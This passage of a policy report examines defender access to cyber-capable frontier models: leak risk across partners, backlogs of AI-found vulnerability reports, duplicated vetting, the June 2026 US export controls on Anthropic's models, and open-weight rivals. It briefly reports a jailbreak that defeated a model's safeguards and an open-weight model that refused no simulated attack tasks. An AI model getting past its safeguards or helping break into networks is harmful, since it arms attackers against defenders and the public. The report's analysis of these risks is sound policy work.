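An intruder who takes over a partner's account can use the model for attacks. The risk that this happens somewhere grows with the number of partners. If each partner has a yearly probability p of letting an outsider in, its chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − p, or 99.8% for an illustrative p of 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the probability that all n partners stay safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

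| Number of partners | Chance of at least one leak, with 0.2% risk each | The same, with 0.05% risk each | Average number of leaks a year, with 0.2% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 33% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 63% | 4 |

If better controls cut each partner's risk to a quarter, a programme with 200 partners would be about as safe as one with 50 was before. But to keep the chance of a leak at 10% with 2,000 partners, the developer would have to cut each partner's risk to about 0.005%, a fortieth of the original figure. Later partners are also likely to be smaller and less secure, which would tend to raise the average risk.

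The risks aren't independent. Many companies use the same cloud services and sign-in systems, so a failure at one supplier could expose dozens of them at once. For a given risk per partner, these links make a year without any leak more likely than the table suggests, but they also make the years with leaks much worse.

With thousands of partners, a developer should expect leaks and try to limit the damage, which depends mainly on what each partner holds. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network, where Meta could not get them back. Glasswing partners send requests to a model that runs on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's servers, so Anthropic can shut out an intruder once someone notices the intrusion.

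The LLaMA case is one of several in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the study, which draws on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts. It concerns outsiders who evaluate models, but giving defenders access creates many of the same risks. The study rates seven types of access against a list of possible harms. Being able to change a model's weights is the most dangerous, and ordinary querying is among the safest. Even so, the study rates querying as a high risk for helping attackers get past safeguards and a medium risk for helping rivals copy the model.

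Hurel and colleagues single out stolen credentials and access that stays open too long as two problems that make all the others worse. In August 2025, intruders stole the credentials of an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases, and took large volumes of customer data. Access can stay open too long when, for instance, nobody closes the accounts after a project finishes. A programme with 50 partners can track departures by hand, but one with 2,000 needs credentials that expire automatically. The study recommends these, along with hardware security keys, checklists for closing accounts, a security assessment before access begins, and a duty to report breaches. Its ratings and remedies rest largely on expert judgement, because companies disclose few incidents.

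Every organisation in the June expansion had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Strict requirements like these conflict with the aim of helping the organisations least protected against attack, because those organisations are the most likely to fail them.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve every patch. An intruder in such an account could still learn about flaws in the customer's code, which is serious for that customer, but couldn't tell the model to attack someone else. OpenAI's partners similarly announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models.

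Small organisations will probably get most of their help through such intermediaries. TechInformed says OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities through them, and treats this reliance as a risk in itself. If one security company serves 500 hospitals, the developer checks one account instead of 500. That account is also far more valuable to an attacker, so it makes sense to put much of the saved effort into protecting it.

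### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

After a model finds a flaw, someone still has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and report it to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

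On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) started publishing counts of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Its 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026) shows how far each stage had progressed in just over five months.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
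| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of patched flaws rose more than sixfold between the two dates, but the backlog of reported, unpatched flaws still grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 149 new reports a week from Anthropic and patched about 23 of the reported flaws. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog.

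That projection is too pessimistic in some ways. Some reports are false alarms, and some real flaws are too minor or too hard to reach for a maintainer to bother with. The patched share of all reports also doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the share that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Some of the newest reports may have only just arrived, but the share would also fall if maintainers couldn't keep up.

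Adding capacity at one stage moves the backlog to the next. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. If it hired twice as many reviewers, it could report confirmed flaws much faster, but they would then wait for maintainers to patch them. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were already badly short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, its teams now consider a maintainer's existing load, as well as the severity of a flaw, when deciding whom to contact.

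Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix flaws reported by outsiders. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A business can assign paid staff to a flaw the same day, without an outsider first having to get a volunteer's attention.

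The figures are also in dispute. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings and only 202 fixes in September. Garrity's follow-up two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted almost 12,000 more findings and just 15 more fixes, for a total of 217. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared this with Anthropic's own numbers and found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 patches also include repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, since a patch protects users whether or not its author writes back, but it is still a small fraction of 5,087. Cornelißen also mentions that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

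Anthropic's accuracy figure of 94% is the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed, but those firms had reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The experience was much worse for curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. In May, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, only one held up, a low-severity flaw. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Experts have searched curl for flaws for years, so new ones may be unusually hard to find there. But Stenberg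 still had to read all 34 reports, and a false alarm can take as long to check as a real flaw.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers the model's findings as soon as a scan finishes, without waiting for human review. Established projects that many others depend on can sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. The service suits well-staffed projects, but for others it would shift the work of checking findings from paid reviewers to volunteers.

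Sending fewer and better reports seems more promising. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen's own small scanning project checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He chose the projects and keeps the count himself, and nobody knows whether the method would work for the 680 projects that Anthropic has written to. But the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that careful preparation gets more flaws fixed.

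Money for maintainers would help too, but so far the offers are mostly credits. Anthropic's $35 million fund pays for Claude to patch flaws and automate parts of the work. The company had already supported the joint repair efforts Akrites and Gold Eagle through Project Glasswing. A model can draft a patch, but a maintainer who knows the program still has to decide whether it breaks something else. After serious flaws in PHP emerged in the autumn, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment in open-source security and addressed its proposals to policymakers. Governments are an obvious source of this money, because everyone benefits from safer shared software and no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

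### Applying to each developer separately

OpenAI began vetting defenders in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and Anthropic built its own programme in the following months. Neither company accepts the other's approval, so a hospital group that wants models from both has to prove its identity and describe its security work twice, and satisfy two sets of rules about keys and devices. If 2,000 organisations each apply to three developers, reviewers have to handle 6,000 applications, and Anthropic is already behind on some of the applications it has received.

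Duplication also affects the maintainers, because several companies now scan the same popular programs and each may report the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November.

With shared verification, a common body would check each applicant once. This would reduce paperwork, but its effect on security is less clear. Suppose that each developer's check wrongly admits one impostor in ten, and that the errors are unrelated. An impostor who applies to two developers then has a 19% chance of getting into at least one programme and a 1% chance of getting into both. With a single shared check that has the same error rate, the impostor has a 10% chance of getting into both programmes and otherwise gets into neither. Fewer impostors would get in, but more of them would have access to both programmes.

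In practice the errors are probably related, because a forged document that fools one developer may well fool the other. Separate checks therefore protect less than the 1% suggests. The developers could also spend the savings on one thorough check. A shared body would still need a good way to correct mistakes. When OpenAI withdrew approvals in August after its own technical error, the affected users could at least apply to Anthropic, whereas under a common system one wrong decision could shut a defender out everywhere.

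Under a sensible compromise, the common body would confirm that a company exists, that its testers hold the certificates it lists, and that it uses the security controls it describes. It would share these findings with developers, and each developer would then decide what access to give, depending on how dangerous its own model is.

Nobody has proposed quite this, but several organisations have suggested parts of it. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic wrote that an independent third-party body, with members from companies and the public sector, might be "the ideal home" for continued work on large cybersecurity projects, but it didn't mention checking applicants. OpenAI's action plan from the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), was about getting AI tools to more defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*,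 the plan called for closer cooperation among AI labs to track misuse and new threats. That would help a developer warn its rivals about a customer it had banned, but it wouldn't reduce the paperwork for honest applicants.

In late August, more than 150 organisations, including Google and Anthropic, backed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, and asks AI companies for funding, training and practical support for defenders with small budgets. It does not ask the companies to recognise one another's checks, which they could do without waiting for a government.

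Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outside evaluators access to frontier models, and describe current decisions as ad hoc. They want developers to agree on common names for levels of access, common security controls and a common way to report incidents. Defenders would benefit from the same agreement. A common list of requirements would be easier to achieve than a common reviewing body, because each developer could keep its own reviewers. Applicants would still need to prepare only one set of documents.

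### Whether early access gave defenders a lasting advantage

Defenders clearly benefited from the programme. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before attackers had general access to a comparable model. Maintainers also patched the flaws Anthropic publicised when it announced Mythos Preview, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Public counts miss many other fixes because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without crediting a model, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many fixes are missing.

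VulnCheck's figures look less impressive. By 9 November it had linked 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the danger was overstated, as VulnCheck believes, or that the defence worked, since the aim was to repair flaws before attackers noticed them.

The jump in duplicates is more informative. VulnCheck reads it as a sign that other people found and reported the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting for review. If that is right, attackers could have found them too. Other models have also improved. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the best language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a six-month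 wait for review may use up most of the head start.

Patches can also help attackers by showing them where to look for flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, secrecy before a patch protects users less, and projects have to release repairs faster. An organisation that installs updates within a day gains from every flaw that Glasswing finds, but one that updates twice a year may be worse off for a while, because each patch it hasn't installed gives attackers a clue. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

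The advantage of early access has probably been real for companies that can repair their own software quickly and push updates to their users. It has been much smaller for open-source projects, and may not exist yet for organisations that run old systems. The AI developers know which applicants they approved early and which had to wait, so they could compare similar organisations from the two groups to see whether the early ones suffered fewer break-ins or patched serious flaws sooner, and whether any difference remained a year later.

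## Government control over who gets access

Developers decide whom to admit to their access programmes, but a government can overrule them. The US government did so in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models and then approved a list of organisations that could regain access to one of them.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, to some Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

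Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. By his account, in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after it refused. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention such a request and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

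On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone that night.

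The order did not fit the problem well. The jailbreak defeated Fable's safeguards, whereas the Mythos 5 partners had passed Anthropic's vetting and already had looser safeguards. Some early partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Anthropic complied but objected that other public models could do the same things. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. But it said officials took the jailbreak as a sign that more serious ones would follow, a concern that Anthropic's tests of other models did little to address.

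On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's department had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands. His letter left the controls on Fable in place.

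The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after this change, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole reason the government relented. Anthropic had also promised to:

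- give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- lend its technical staff to government testers;
- supply computing power for government research.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

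### Why using a model might count as an export

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for dual-use items. BIS usually writes general rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* describes the tool as established but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

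Under the "deemed export" rule, an export can also happen without anything crossing a border. The rule covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, a term that excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats the conversation as an export to Canada because the colleague could take the information home.

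The rule makes sense for the manufacturing process because the colleague learns how to carry it out. Someone who uses Fable sends a request to a server and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

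Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities by distillation, so access to the model is nearly as good as possessing it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers a controlled release when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code one.

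Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control, and the legal argument is different for each.

| What counts as the export | Who is affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of the developer who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control wouldn't reach them |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with building an attack tool | Users who get such answers | Commerce would have to link the answers to items it already controls, and harmless answers would remain legal |
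| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Commerce's letter applied to the models as a whole, so it depended on the last and weakest of these arguments. One of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. That provision might justify cutting off a user in Moscow, but the letter also cut off hospitals in London. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

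Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best defence of the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the facts later. This is a good reason for a short suspension, but it becomes less persuasive the longer officials have had to check the facts. It also does little to explain why vetted Mythos partners in allied countries had to lose access too.

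A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which did not settle whether it had the power to impose them.

Even a lawful rule of this kind would be hard to follow. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers that an inspector can check. A model involves no shipment to inspect, and its direct users are only some of the people who depend on it. Suppose a Texas retailer has a tool that automatically sends new code to Fable for review, and a programmer in its Mumbai office uses the tool without knowing which model is behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use may also be covered, so the retailer would have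 to trace every tool that calls the model and check the nationality of everyone who can use those tools.

Identity checks in access programmes solve only part of this problem. They could in principle reveal an individual applicant's nationality. But an organisation proves only its own identity and that of the person applying on its behalf, so the checks do not reveal the citizenship of everyone else on its testing team.

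### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed an order that set up a much more cooperative arrangement. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides this using classified tests of hacking ability.
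2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will have early access.

The 30 days come before the restricted release, so the public may wait much longer. A developer that wanted its partners to start on 1 October would give the government the model as early as 1 September, and the public would get it only after the restricted release.

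The order also covers defence. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm reported flaws, and decide which patches are most urgent. This could spare open-source maintainers some duplicate reports. Anthropic has promised to take part.

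The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes that it creates a lasting system, with NSA benchmarks and a review window managed by the government. The letter to Anthropic soon showed another limit on how voluntary the scheme is, because the order does not take away powers that agencies already claim under other laws.

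The White House said in August that the framework was complete, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but kept the details private. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, but secrecy about the procedure itself is harder to justify.

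### What the government does in practice

The government first tried the new arrangement before its design was finished. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

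OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI did further tests and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House then cleared a general release for 9 July.

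OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and legally it was. But it decided to cooperate two weeks after the government had forced its main rival to take two models offline, and could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company as writing that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners around the world, among others.

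CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with five developers let the government learn about a model before its release, but don't give the government power to stop the release.

The government also helps decide on individual applicants. US officials and Anthropic jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier of the company's Cyber Verification Program. The officials may well know about threats to critical systems that Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic doesn't specify which agency takes part, what it checks, or who decides if the company and the officials disagree. A rejected applicant could struggle to correct a mistake in a classified file it can't see.

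| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Legal order | Request to the developer | Joint review of applications |
| Who could have access | At first nobody, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies | Organisations that pass the review |
| Duration | 18 days | About two weeks | Permanent feature of the programme |

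### The view from outside the United States

Foreign organisations had only a small share of access even before the controls. Most of the roughly 50 original partners were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The expansion on 2 June included organisations overseas, and Anthropic said it intended to include them in future expansions too. Ten days later, the US government made that plan subject to its permission.

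The partial release of 26 June helped only American institutions. When Fable returned for all users on 1 July, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. A foreign bank could therefore use the public model, whose safeguards block much security work, while approved American banks could use the version meant for defence.

Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated that they now depend on decisions made in Washington. A foreign hospital or ministry that builds its security work around an American model can lose access within hours because of a dispute it has no part in. It can't vote out the officials responsible, and it may not learn the reason, since Commerce sends "is informed" letters privately.

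Using a second American supplier offers less protection than it seems to. On 26 June, only organisations approved by the US government could use Anthropic's strongest model or OpenAI's newest one. A country could instead develop its own models (known as sovereign AI). This would avoid the risk of a sudden cut-off, but the computing power would be expensive and the model might still be weaker. Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard, and nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the user's own machines. A sensible foreign defender might use the best American model while it is available and keep an open-weight one ready.

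The controls also affected customers' trust in American companies. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck said security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on models that could disappear from the market after a high-profile launch. Keven Knight, chief executive of the security firm Talion, pointed out in the same article that a Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, had just launched a platform similar to Mythos. He thought the United States couldn't restrict its own model for much longer without leaving Western organisations behind.

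American officials have reason to look closely at foreign partners, because even a partner in a friendly country can have suppliers, owners or staff that make a leak more likely. They worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations with close links to China, and were reportedly thinking of a South Korean telecommunications company. This risk justifies checking each partner, as the government did for the American organisations on its list, but not treating every foreign organisation as equally risky.

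Foreign organisations can now apply to Anthropic's access programme, which accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation, as evidence for its middle tier. Applying for the highest tier is more awkward for them, because a European firm that tests its own country's power grid would have to describe this work in an application that the US government helps to review.

Foreign governments may also have trouble finding out what a new model can do. ITPro reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had not taken part in testing before an Anthropic release. A government in that position has to rely on what the developer or American officials choose to share.

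### How much say a government should have

Governments have information about applicants that developers don't. A developer would probably approve a telecommunications company that has genuine customers, certified testers and good account security, but an intelligence agency might know that one of the company's contractors works for a foreign military. OpenAI's June proposal for federal legislation listed classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and secure computing facilities among the things that only the federal government can provide.

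In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on that proposal, Khan (2026) accepts that these are real assets but doubts that they are ready for use. Agencies would need to get security clearances for the right people and set up ways to share secrets with them, which could be harder than gathering the intelligence. In the telecommunications example, the agency's knowledge helps only if the agency can warn the developer without exposing its source.

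Legitimacy is another reason to involve governments. A developer that chooses which banks and hospitals get the best defences is making a public decision, and Reddie points out that its commercial incentives may conflict with the public's interests. Voters can at least replace a government. But this argument is weaker if officials approve partners in private using unpublished criteria, because the public can then check their choices no better than it could check Anthropic's.

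A government can also apply one set of rules to everyone. Both leading developers want this in some form, but they disagree about how much power the government should have. OpenAI's proposal would require testing by CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

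Either system would need enough testers. If five developers each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, the government would be reviewing about 2.5 models at a time on average (30 models × 30 days = 900 days of review, spread over 365). The workload would be harder to manage when several developers released models in the same month, as they did in June, though the average seems manageable. An overworked agency would let models through untested under OpenAI's plan and delay safe ones under Anthropic's.

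The June episode is the main evidence for caution. Customers had a few hours' notice at most. More than 100 technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government in a letter that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less visible workarounds. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes an anonymous legal expert who asked why any developer would volunteer for government testing if the government might act so drastically on evidence the developer considered wrong. The tip came from Amazon, but a developer could still conclude that telling officials less is safer.

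The suspicion of political motives is harder to judge. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and in April officials were negotiating to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview while still trying to blacklist the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

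On the other hand, the government restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks and lifted the controls on Anthropic quickly, and neither action fits a simple plan to punish one company. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request, that would also explain why it received an order while OpenAI received only a request. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the government meant to punish Anthropic. Even if officials acted in good faith, developers now have a reason to build good relations with them. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies to spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of improving their products.

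Clear rules would help with most of these problems. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce, among other things, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access. A good procedure would settle such questions in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical level of ability that worries it, so that every developer would know whether its models reached that level. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the June events an example of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

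Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the procedure. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. A law along those lines could allow an emergency suspension of a few days, then require officials to show the developer their evidence and let a court or an independent technical body review it. It could also exempt vetted defenders, including those in allied countries, unless the danger came from them. Under such a law, officials could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but the partners using Mythos 5 to repair their own software could probably have kept using it.

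## Rival developers: unequal safeguards and limits on cooperation

One developer's restrictions protect the public only until another developer offers the same capability with weaker safeguards. Someone who wants help breaking into a network can try several companies' models and use whichever refuses least. The same limit applied in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's two newest models offline but attackers could still use every other model on the market.

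The problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies could build such a model and each independently had a 90% chance of restricting it, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

### How quickly others matched Mythos

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). It warned that these companies "could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse".

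*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) cites sceptics who say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had arguably already reached Mythos's level of cyber capability. But GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can watch for abuse, improve its classifiers and close accounts.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up these options. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

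One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, got to step 11 on average. In a July evaluation published by NIST, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI got to step 17, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on a new set of simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro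 succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. AISI didn't need to jailbreak K3.1 Pro, because it refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to mean much, and the simulated networks had no defenders trying to remove the intruder. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. K3.1 Pro therefore reached the level the best closed models had in June, but the best closed models had improved since then.

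Anthropic's estimate still looks accurate, if slightly cautious, since anyone could download a comparable model a few weeks before the six months were up. Its prediction that "many" companies would reach that level is harder to confirm. The evidence is clear for OpenAI and Moonshot, but it may take until next summer to see how many others join them.

Neither Moonshot nor any government can recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the capabilities of today's best closed models to become available in open-weight models in 2027.

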